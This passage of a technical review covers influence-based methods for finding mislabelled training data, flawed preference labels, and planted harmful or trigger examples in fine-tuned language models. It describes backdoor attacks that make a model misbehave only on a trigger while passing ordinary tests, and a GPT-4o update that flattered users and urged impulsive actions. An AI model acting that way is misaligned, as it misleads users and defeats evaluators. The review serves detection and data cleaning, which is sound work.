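Li and colleagues call q the gradient allocation. For the smaller of their two networks, q is a list of about 2.95 million shares. The class average, μ_c, is the mean of q over all examples labelled c.

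The next step measures how well an example fits its label. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two allocations have the same pattern and lower when they differ. The margin is

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − the largest cos(q(y), μ_c) among the other classes c

Before comparing an example with its own class, the audit removes that example from the class average. A negative margin means the allocation resembles another class more than the labelled one.

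Finally, the audit picks the most similar other class, a, and recomputes the gradient with a as the label. If m(a) > m(y), it flags the example and proposes a as the correction. Suppose the mislabelled cat has a similarity of 0.60 to the "dog" average and 0.62 to the "cat" average, a margin of −0.02. With the label "cat", the similarities might become 0.80 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", a margin of 0.25, so the audit flags it. Under the label "dog", the gradient combined a cat's activations with a dog's error pattern and matched neither class well.

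In practice, learning a wrong label also changes the activations, especially near the output. Li and colleagues found that auditing only the last block of the finished network gave an AUC of 0.919, while auditing the last four blocks gave 0.965. Extending the audit to the last twelve blocks barely improved the AUC further. Both parts of the normalisation also matter. The AUC was 0.784 without the division by the sum, and 0.765 with the division but without the absolute values.

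### Results on human labels

The main test used CIFAR-10N, a relabelling of the CIFAR-10 training images by paid online workers. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) describes three labels for each image from a pool of 747 workers. The "aggregate" set takes the majority answer, and 9% of its labels are wrong. A set with one worker's answer per image has 17% wrong. The "worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

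Li and colleagues trained two standard image networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs, by which time the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. On the "worst" set, ranking the images by allocation margin still gave an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, while the loss, the gradient length and self-influence gave only 0.73 to 0.76. They computed self-influence with TracIn at the final checkpoint and did not test the version with an inverse Hessian. They repeated the comparison in 22 combinations of network and noisy image labels. In every one, the label-swap score, m(a) − m(y), had the highest AUC of the scores computed from the finished network.

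In a sample of 5,000 images from the "worst" set, about 1,970 had wrong labels. The audit of ViT-S flagged about 1,445 images, and just over 1,400 of those were mislabelled, a precision of 97% and a recall of about 72%. The most obvious check, looking for images where the model's prediction differs from the label, found at most 1% of the errors, because the model had learned to predict the other wrong labels.

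Recall was lower where the errors were subtler. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, it was 45% for ViT-S and 31% for ConvNeXt-T. About a third of the wrong labels name a close relative of the true class, such as another kind of tree. The ViT-S audit found 28% of these and 54% of the others. Another test used one label drawn at random from about 51 human answers for each image, which made 5.2% of the labels wrong. The ViT-S audit found only 24% of these errors, with a precision of 89%. Most of the errors were on images that people also found hard to classify.

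Because the audit misses errors, the share of images that it flags usually understates the share with wrong labels. The two are related by

share flagged = true share wrong × recall / precision

For the "worst" set this is 39.4% × 0.72 / 0.97, or about 29%. Li and colleagues treat the figure from a fully trained network as a lower bound. After only two epochs, before the network had learned the errors, the audit flagged 38.8%, very close to the true rate.

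### Retraining without the flagged images

Li and colleagues also removed the flagged images and retrained the networks. Test accuracy rose in all 22 combinations, by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random images changed it by less than 2 points. The largest gain, 47 points, came from a dataset in which the researchers had replaced 60% of the labels at random, and few real datasets have so many wrong labels. On the "worst" human labels, accuracy rose by 17.0 points for ViT-S and 11.6 for ConvNeXt-T. On the human-labelled sets with at most 9% wrong labels, it rose by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

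These gains contrast with the loss of accuracy that Feldman and Zhang saw when they removed ImageNet images with high memorisation scores, many of which were rare but correctly labelled. The audit flags far fewer correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with their original labels, it removed at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points. A company could therefore delete the flagged images without checking them, at least when wrong labels are common. A reviewer who checked them could keep the images and correct the labels instead. The proposed class was correct for 73% of the wrong labels in the median case, but for only 39% in the worst.

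### Checkpoints and confident learning

The audit's advantage disappears when more than the finished network is available. The table gives AUCs for ViT-S on human labels.

| Score | What it needs | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Finished network | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.797 |
| Label-swap | Finished network | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.912 |
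| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Loss after two epochs | One early checkpoint | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.932 |
| Confident learning | Four more training runs | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.925 |

TracIn beats the audit on three of the four sets. Over all 22 combinations, the audit's mean AUC was slightly higher (0.949 against 0.935), but the difference was not statistically significant. The loss after two epochs is among the simplest scores to compute, and it beats both TracIn and the audit of the finished network on all four sets. This makes it a good first score to try for anyone who still has an early checkpoint or can train for two epochs.

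Confident learning avoids the problem of learned labels by using a model to predict only the labels of examples it was not trained on. *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) describes the procedure. The user splits the training data into, say, four parts and trains four models, each on a different three of the parts. Each model then predicts class probabilities for the part left out of its training.

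The method next sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class for examples labelled with it. An example becomes a suspect if the probability of some other class exceeds that class's threshold. For instance, if images labelled "lynx" receive an average "lynx" probability of 0.5, and an image labelled "cat" receives a "lynx" probability of 0.6, the method counts that image as probably a mislabelled lynx. Each class needs its own threshold because models are more confident about some classes than others, and a single cut-off would flag too many examples from the easy classes or too few from the hard ones. The counts for every pair of given and suspected labels form a table called the confident joint, which the method also uses to estimate how often annotators mistake one class for another.

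Confident learning thus uses something close to one of the two terms in the memorisation score, the chance of predicting a label without having trained on it. Li and colleagues compared it with the audit of ViT-S on 11 noisy datasets. Its mean AUC was 0.969 and the audit's was 0.958, a difference that could be due to chance. Its flags were less precise (85% against 94%), but it came closer to the true share of wrong labels. Retraining gave almost identical accuracy, 90.3% with confident learning and 90.2% with the audit. Confident learning's four extra training runs took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, while an audit of 5,000 images took 14 seconds. For models of this size, 23 minutes is seldom a problem. The audit makes more sense for a model that takes a lot of computation to train, or one whose training recipe the new owner doesn't have.

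### Errors that models learn as a pattern

Wrong labels that support one another, like those of the hairless cats all marked "dog", also occur in real data. Lim and colleagues looked for such errors in the CIFAR-10N set in which 17% of the labels are wrong. Their test group contained the wrong labels and an equal number of correct ones, and they trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of that group. They used these networks to estimate memorisation scores much as Feldman and Zhang did.

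For some images, networks predicted the wrong label more than 60% of the time whether or not they had trained on the image, so the memorisation scores were below 0.4. Many of these images formed tight groups of similar pictures. In one group, workers had often labelled deer as "horse", though Lim and colleagues suspect that some of the deer are really moose. In another, workers had labelled airplanes as ships or birds. Computer-generated wrong labels with the same rate of confusion between classes fell into this category much less often. A detector that performs well on randomly planted errors may therefore miss a mistake that several annotators share.

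Li and colleagues came close to testing this when they changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to the label of a similar class. Confident learning's AUC fell to 0.691 and TracIn's to 0.709, while the label-swap audit's was still 0.935 on the same images. Only 56% of the images that confident learning flagged were mislabelled. But the relabelled images were chosen at random from each class, and most images in the class kept their true label. The experiment therefore does not show how the audit would handle a tight group like the deer, in which nearly every picture has the same wrong label.

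### Labels for text

The audit was much weaker on text. Li and colleagues trained three language models to classify news articles and sentence pairs in nine settings, with about 40% of the labels wrong. The label-swap score again had the highest AUC of the scores computed from the finished model. Its mean AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the other finished-model scores and 0.760 for TracIn computed over checkpoints.

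On news articles with human labelling errors, the audit of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, flagged under 1% of the examples on average, although 37.4% had wrong labels. Even if every flag was correct, it found only about 2% of the errors. On the sentence tasks, after one epoch and before the models had learned the wrong labels, the audit flagged 40% to 47% of the examples, when 39% to 40% were actually mislabelled. Fitting therefore hides wrong labels much more thoroughly in these text models than in the image networks, so an early checkpoint is more useful for the text models.

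Shevchenko and Bruches compared two other methods, confident learning and dataset cartography, on Russian text. They planted no errors, which is closer to how people would use the methods. Dataset cartography follows a single model through training. After each of ten epochs, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every example's label. The mean of the ten probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. If both are low, the model fails to learn the example throughout training, so the label is suspect. To choose what to remove, the researchers sorted the examples by confidence and put the cut-off where the curve of sorted values bends most sharply.

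They removed the flagged examples, retrained a Russian language model, and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

| Dataset | Method | Examples removed | F1 before | F1 after | F1 after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in 49,123 forum messages | Confident learning | 3.8% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
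| | Dataset cartography | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Acceptability of 8,524 sentences | Confident learning | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| | Dataset cartography | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Whether one text follows from another, 2,337 pairs | Confident learning | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |
| | Dataset cartography | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Filtering improved the model in only one of the six cases. The gain was 0.013, or roughly four of the 290 or so test pairs, and each figure comes from a single training run. Shevchenko and Bruches take the 35.5% of pairs that were flagged as a sign of substantial labelling errors in that dataset, but accept that some flags may be false. Most of them could well be false, because a model with an F1 score of 0.644 gets about a third of the test pairs wrong, so it would disagree with about a third of the training labels even if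 all of them were correct.

Nobody checked the flagged examples by hand, so it is unknown what fraction of them were mislabelled. The comparison with random removal suggests that the flags carry some information, especially on the smallest dataset, where removing flagged examples did far less damage than removing random ones. But the comparison can't show whether the flagged examples were mislabelled or just difficult. On the acceptability dataset, 1,289 of the 1,567 sentences that confident learning flagged came from the smaller class, "unacceptable". Removing correctly labelled but difficult examples from that class would explain why the F1 score fell.

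### Scores that change from run to run

An influence score can also depend on chance events in training, such as the order of the data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images of the same class. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across several random seeds, influence functions and TracIn both selected noticeably different sets of influential images from run to run.

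Their remedy is to define influence as a statistical test. Imagine many training runs with an example and many without it, and record some outcome of each run, such as the loss on a test image. The example is influential if the two sets of outcomes are easy to tell apart. An observer who tries to tell them apart makes two kinds of mistake. Write α for the rate of deciding "left out" when the example was included, and β for the rate of deciding "included" when it was left out. The influence is then

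μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the observer can only guess, both rates are 0.5 and μ is 0. If both rates are 0.16, μ is about 2, which means that the two sets of outcomes look like bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. This is the same problem as membership inference, and Panda and colleagues took their mathematics from research on auditing privacy.

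Training the model hundreds of times for each example would take too much compute, so f-INE collects its outcomes within a single run. After each epoch, it measures how closely the gradients of a random batch of examples match the gradient on the test image, with and without the example of interest in the batch.

With 20% of the digit labels changed at random, f-INE's average recall in finding wrong labels was only 0.05% higher than TracIn's, and 3.83% higher than that of influence functions. On CIFAR-10 it was again level with TracIn, but its recall had a variance of 0.01 over three runs, compared with 0.02 for TracIn. Its benefit over TracIn for finding wrong labels is small and lies in steadier recall.

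The label-swap audit's overall accuracy on images was also steady, with an AUC between 0.961 and 0.969 over five runs on the "worst" labels with ViT-S. On text, the AUC for RoBERTa on pairs of questions ranged from 0.601 to 0.837, partly because the model learned the wrong labels in some runs but not in others. Individual flags can change even when the AUC is stable, and Li and colleagues do not report how many examples the audit flags in every run. It would be sensible to repeat the audit on a second model trained with a different seed before relying on a flag against a particular record.

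### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test than digits or animals. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs using CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They changed 20% of the positive labels to negative to imitate a group of patients whose illness goes unrecorded. They then measured influence on test images that the network had misclassified, rather than self-influence, because they expected mislabelled training examples to be among the most harmful.

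The first test used handwritten 4s and 9s, with 20% of the 9s relabelled as 4s. With a suitable cut-off, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, which implies a precision of about 96%. For one misclassified digit, the ten most harmful training images all had wrong labels.

For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten highest-scoring training images had wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues regard this as better than chance, but one test image is weak evidence. If about a tenth of the training images were mislabelled, a random ten would include three or more mislabelled images about 7% of the time. Across all the misclassified X-rays, mislabelled training images tended to have higher scores than correctly labelled ones, though the scores overlapped heavily. Some of the correctly labelled images with the highest scores contained odd patterns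 or artefacts.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well enough, and that their influence function was too rough because it covered only the network's last layer. The method also depends on reliable labels for the test images. If the same clinicians missed the same illness in one of those images, the network's prediction would match the wrong label and the image would not count as misclassified.

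### Checking labels without seeing the data

A hospital may want an outside auditor to check its labels but not want to share its images. The label-swap audit allows this because the auditor needs only the similarities between each image and the class averages. With K classes, the hospital computes 2K + 4 numbers per image (24 for ten classes) on its own machines and sends them to the auditor with two summary numbers for each class.

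Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the images from these numbers. They assumed the attacker had more information than the auditor would, including the trained model and a set of similar labelled images, and trained a network to do the reconstruction. Its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average image of the class. Among 1,000 candidate images, the original was the nearest match to its reconstruction 0.67% of the time. With the trained model's final features, which a simpler audit would require, the rate was 3.0%.

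Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the numbers leak a little information. On one CIFAR-100 dataset the rate was 2.3%. The test covered only one kind of attack and did not measure whether the numbers would help with membership inference. Li and colleagues name a formal guarantee, such as differential privacy, as a next step, and a hospital would have good reason to wait for one.

### When wrong labels are rare

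Many of these experiments used data in which 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong, but established datasets are usually much cleaner. Shevchenko and Bruches cite an average error rate of 3.4% in the test sets of ten popular datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Precision drops sharply as errors become rarer, even if the detector works as well as before.

If 1% of 100,000 training examples have wrong labels, a detector with 90% recall finds 900 of the 1,000 errors. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 correctly labelled examples, that adds 4,950 false alarms, so only 900 of the 5,850 flagged examples are errors, a precision of about 15%. If 40% of the labels were wrong, the same detector would find 36,000 errors and raise 3,000 false alarms, a precision of about 92%.

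When few labels are wrong, a low false-alarm rate therefore matters more than high recall. On the CIFAR-10N set with 9% wrong labels, the audit of ViT-S found only about half of the errors but wrongly flagged only roughly 0.3% of the correct labels. If those rates held with 1% of labels wrong, the audit would flag about 820 of the 100,000 examples, and about 500 of them would be errors, a precision of around 60%. A reviewer would do far less work per error found than with the detector that finds 90% of errors. But deleting the flagged examples without review would discard about 320 correctly labelled examples and leave the other 500 errors in the data.

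## Finding wrong preferences in human feedback data

Chat models learn partly from labels that record which of two answers a person preferred. Mistakes in these labels are harder to define than mistakes in image labels, because a photograph of a cat has a correct label even if the annotator gets it wrong.

Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, r. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then minimises

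loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the annotator had marked the other answer, the loss would be 2.13 and training would push the scores the opposite way. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so it picks up whatever habits the marks reward.

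Some of those habits are unsafe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which probably helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery.

### Influence on a trusted set

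In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to find the comparisons that cause such habits. Their method needs a small trusted set of comparisons, labelled the way the developer wants. For each training comparison, an influence function estimates how much the reward model's loss on the trusted set would rise if that comparison were given more weight. A high score indicates a harmful comparison. Self-influence would be a poor substitute because it can miss mistakes that many annotators share.

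The computation is large even though the researchers adjusted only a small part of an 8-billion-parameter model. Each comparison's gradient has 42 million entries and takes 160 megabytes, so 100,000 comparisons would need 15.6 terabytes. DataInf, an existing approximation, reduces the inverse Hessian to products between pairs of gradients, so it's enough to store a compressed gradient that preserves those products.

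To compress a gradient, the method shuffles its entries, multiplies each by a random +1 or −1, and sums them within 65,536 equal-sized bins. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs. In the product of two compressed gradients, the signs on matching entries cancel, while the unwanted cross-products have random signs and average to roughly zero. Each gradient shrinks to 256 kilobytes, and all 100,000 fit in 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing them took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. Accuracy in the tests below was almost unchanged.

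### Planted preferences for long and flattering answers

Min and colleagues deliberately biased some of the labels in two samples of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences. In one sample, they switched the preferred answer from the shorter to the longer one in 6.56% of comparisons. In the other, they switched it to the more flattering answer in 4.17% of comparisons, using flattery ratings from two language models.

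The trusted sets came from the dataset's own validation comparisons and were not specially verified. One contained the 2,629 comparisons in which the annotator had chosen the shorter answer, and the other contained the 171 in which the annotator had chosen the less flattering one. Random subsets of 50 to 100 comparisons worked nearly as well as the full sets.

The table compares influence with four other scores. Two use the reward model's confidence in the marked answer and its overall uncertainty. The other two measure how far a comparison lies from the trusted set in the model's internal activations. The precision figures follow from the published false-alarm rates and the number of planted errors.

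| Score | AUC, length | Precision at 80% recall, length | AUC, flattery | Precision at 80% recall, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 14% | 0.711 | 6% |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 8% | 0.585 | 5% |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 8% | 0.533 | 5% |
| Distance from the trusted average | 0.576 | 7% | 0.560 | 4% |
| Distance from the nearest trusted examples | 0.582 | 7% | 0.533 | 4% |
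| Random order | 0.5 | 7% | 0.5 | 4% |

Influence has a clear lead, but finding 80% of the planted errors would mean reading about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons for length and more than half of them for flattery. Min and colleagues also asked two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick the more helpful answer. At the same false-alarm rate, influence found between 5 and 26 percentage points more of the planted errors than they did, though this is weak evidence of how current models would do.

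The length test also favours influence, because its trusted set contains only comparisons that the shorter answer won. A reviewer who knew the bias could flag every comparison that the longer answer won. That rule would catch all the planted errors and, judging by how often longer answers win in this dataset, have an AUC of about 0.65 to 0.7. Influence does better than this rule, but the table makes its advantage look larger than it is.

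### Checking real marks by hand

Some of the false alarms may be real mistakes by the original annotators. To find out, Min and colleagues ran the method on the unaltered marks. Four people, including two study authors, then reread the 100 comparisons scored as most harmful and 100 random ones, without knowing which answer the original annotator had chosen.

| Comparisons | Judged mislabelled | Judged correct | Tie |
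|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most harmful, flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, flattery | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Some of the flagged preference labels are hard to justify. For example, one question was whom to call when locked out of a car. The annotator preferred an answer recommending an app for getting a jump-start over a shorter one suggesting the manufacturer's roadside assistance.

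For length, a flagged comparison was 3.6 times as likely as a random one to be judged mislabelled, and for flattery, 1.7 times as likely. This makes the list worth reading, but more than a third of the flagged labels were judged correct, so reversing them all automatically would introduce many new errors. The list is also far from complete. If 13% of the 15,000 comparisons in the length sample are mislabelled, the top 100 contain only 47 of about 1,950 errors.

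### Guiding a labeller towards an expert's criteria

Influence can also show a labeller how their judgements differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who marks 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who marks 8,218. Both see the same scores from real annotators for each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. Alice weights correctness at 1.04 and verbosity at −0.33. In one of five versions, Bob weights them at 1.1 and 3, so he picks long answers that Alice would reject.

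The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's marks and computed each mark's influence on the loss over Alice's set. They treated the more harmful half as mistakes, then fitted a linear rule to the four scores to best separate the two halves. The weights in that rule became Bob's new criteria. His agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8 percentage points on average. The same procedure with the two distance scores lowered it. The reward model's accuracy on Alice's comparisons rose by only 2.2 points.

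The experiment used no human labellers. A human in Bob's role might score an answer's correctness differently from Alice, and could not adjust his judgement using thousands of influence scores. Min and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Whose preferences count as errors

The experiment treats Alice's weights as correct, and any use of the method must likewise choose what to treat as correct. When Min and colleagues replaced the trusted set for length with comparisons that the longer answer had won, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, and the planted errors ranked among the most helpful comparisons. A trusted set of short preferred answers from another dataset, with different kinds of prompts, gave an AUC of only 0.620.

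Retraining shows the same dependence. In the length experiment, reversing the most harmful 9.84% of preference labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 50% to 64% on comparisons that the shorter answer had won, but lowered it from 45% to 38% on those that the longer answer had won. The change mostly shifted the model towards favouring shorter answers. Overall accuracy went from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. In the flattery experiment, overall accuracy rose more, from about 64% to 70%.

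Some preference labels are wrong by any reasonable standard. *RE-PO* (2025), which presents a method for training on unreliable preferences, describes a prompt that asked for only a single number, where the preferred answer gave the number and then a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. Most disagreements are less clear-cut. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per comparison. The annotators disagreed on 39% of the comparisons in one and 24% in the other. When the researchers read samples of these disagreements, more than 75% involved matters such as style or an unclear prompt. The level of detail played a part in 38% and 44% of them, respectively, and errors in an answer in only 14% and 24%. Length, which Min and colleagues treat as a bias, is therefore also one of the most common differences in taste.

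Annotators can also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two datasets often rated similar prompts inconsistently, so some ratings may not reflect a stable preference. Estimates of the error rate vary accordingly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of HH-RLHF, a large human preference dataset. People who reread two random samples of Anthropic-HH comparisons for Min and colleagues rejected 13% of one and 33% of the other.

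### Minority opinions and shared errors

A simplified case shows whose votes the method would flag. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimate that 18% of annotators in one dataset prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists. Suppose a reward model learns only the difference in score between lists and paragraphs, from 82 votes for lists and 18 for paragraphs. It will settle on a difference that gives lists a 0.82 probability of being preferred.

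If everyone who built the trusted set prefers lists, a wider gap would lower the trusted loss, so all 18 votes for paragraphs count as harmful. If the trusted set is evenly split, the gap is already too wide, so the 82 votes for lists count as harmful. If the trusted set has the same 82–18 split as the training data, the trusted loss is already at its minimum, so no vote counts as harmful.

A minority's labels are therefore at risk of being deleted or reversed when its views are rarer in the trusted set than among the annotators, which can easily happen when a few experts or employees build the set. Deleting the labels would leave the reward model with less evidence that anyone holds those views, and reversing them would record these people as preferring the opposite. The risk grows when a small trusted set guides the labelling of a much larger one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-verified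 comparisons to guide language models in labelling about a million more, which can spread the verifiers' tastes as well as their careful judgements.

One alternative is to keep the disagreement in the data. Standard reward models favour one answer about as firmly when annotators are split as when they agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model trained to predict a range of opinions distinguished the two cases better, with an AUC 0.16 higher. Movva and colleagues learned each annotator's preference for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations, which slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices.

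The evenly matched case, in which no vote is harmful, also explains why the method misses errors that the trusted set shares. On LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and that voters often chose toxic or otherwise unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, while guessing would score 25%. A trusted set drawn from the same voters would contain the same preferences, so the method would miss these errors. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because the users who tried the new model liked it.

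Movva and colleagues found the problem without a trusted set. They trained a small network to identify how paired answers differ, had a language model describe each difference in words, and measured which differences predicted the votes. Reversing the 1,000 votes that most strongly reflected the preference against refusals raised the safety score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. The researchers still had to decide that these votes were wrong, but they had a plain-language description of the preference behind them. Influence scores don't provide one, so a reviewer has to infer the preference from the flagged comparisons.

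### Whether cleaning improves the model

Later attempts to clean real preference data with influence scores have had modest results. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and scored each pair against 100 validation pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs scored as most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

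Accuracy may be a poor measure of the benefit, however. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 16% of the labels at random halved the average score gap in one reward model, and swapping 33% did so in another, while accuracy barely fell. The models also came to rely more on length as the labels got worse.

Comparisons that agree moderately with a trusted set can be better to train on than those that agree most strongly. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by their influence on a validation set and continued training two small language models on each third. The most harmful third made the models worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The most helpful third improved them at first, but then they overfitted to a narrow group of comparisons. The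 middle third gave steady improvement. They also found that a comparison can help one model and harm another, so flags made for one model may not suit another.

Handling a flagged comparison correctly matters as much as finding it. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, none of them based on influence functions. The most consistent method removed a comparison when most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with the human label. This raised the trained language model's average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.32 to 8.48 on a safety dataset. Reversing the same labels, rather than removing the comparisons, lowered the safety score to 3.18. Many of the flagged comparisons that Yeh and Li read had vague prompts and two poor answers, so neither label would have taught the model anything useful.

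The scores in this comparison came from another reward model, which may favour the same kinds of responses as the committee. Yeh and Li checked a sample of 50 comparisons with human judges, who largely agreed with a language model's verdicts. But they could not measure how many wrong preferences each method had found or how many correct ones it had discarded, because no dataset records which preferences are correct.

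## Finding corrupted answers and planted triggers in a fine-tuned language model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often a few thousand questions and answers. A few bad examples can do a lot of damage at this stage. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples that make the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, so the model still passes ordinary tests. Influence scores seem well suited to finding such examples, because they estimate which training examples made a given bad answer more likely.

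In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, and got mostly negative results. In one test they mixed 20 harmful answers with up to 230 harmless ones. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Fine-tuning on the largest mixture raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 obeyed from 0.24% to about 90%. In another test they planted examples with one, three or five different triggers.

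They then took bad answers from the models and ranked the training examples by their influence on each answer. Two of the three influence estimates used an approximate inverse Hessian, and the third used only products of gradients. For comparison, they also tried representation similarity, which measures how alike the network's internal activations are on two pieces of text, without using gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was of the right kind, either harmful or containing the same trigger as the query.

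| Test | Influence estimates | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 82.5–95% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21% | 96–98% |
| One trigger | 72–82% | 100% |
| Five triggers | 16–43% | 96–100% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, some of the influence estimates were right less than 8% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. For an answer about insider trading, one of them ranked a text on recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Representation similarity ranked instructions for identity theft first.

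Representation similarity was less good at finding all the harmful examples. Its 20 highest-ranked examples included about half of the 20 harmful ones for Llama 2 and only 16% for Mistral. The test also favoured this method, because examples counted as influential if they were the same kind of text as the query, and representation similarity measures resemblance directly. Li and colleagues partly addressed this bias by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On two of three datasets, the models trained on the examples selected by representation similarity were more accurate.

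### Why the influence estimates failed

Li and colleagues partly blame approximation error. Under LoRA, they argue, the loss has almost no curvature in most directions. Adding the usual stabilising constant to the Hessian then makes it nearly the same in every direction, so its inverse does little more than rescale all the scores. This would explain why the estimates with an inverse Hessian performed much like the one without it. They also point out that the derivation of influence functions assumes fine-tuning has converged, and it is hard to tell when it has.

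Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13, as did fine-tuning on harmful data, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This evidence is weak because influence functions use the direction of a change as well as its size, and the two datasets moved the parameters in quite different directions. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, as they would be after two shifts of 0.13 at right angles (√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18).

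In September 2026, largely the same group offered another explanation in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, the paper that traces many disputes between influence methods to differences in what they measure. Li and colleagues single out the choice of behaviour, which in most methods is the loss on the query, often only because it is convenient. They write the usual estimates in a common form:

influence of z on q ≈ −s(q)ᵀ K(q, z) t(z)

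Here t(z) describes how the loss on training example z responds to the model's outputs, and s(q) describes how the chosen behaviour on the query q responds to them. K measures how much a parameter change that alters the outputs on z would also alter the outputs on q. Representation similarity amounts to using a version of K without the other two terms, so it gives the same score to two training examples with identical pictures but different labels.

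The choice of behaviour changes s(q). If the behaviour is the loss and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the entry of s(q) for that class is only −0.01, so the query contributes little. If the behaviour is the target logit, the raw score for the correct class before the network converts its scores into probabilities, the entry is 1 however confident the model is. A third option, the hard margin, is the target logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

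### The same choice on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues tested these options on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had random wrong labels. Unlike the label-swap audit, this approach needs a trusted set, here 5,000 correctly labelled images. A training image ranks high if it appears to harm the model's behaviour on the trusted images.

They report average precision, which averages the precision of the flagged list as the cut-off moves down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.20, the share of bad examples.

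| Method | Loss | Target logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity at the finished model | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Inverse-Hessian estimate | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

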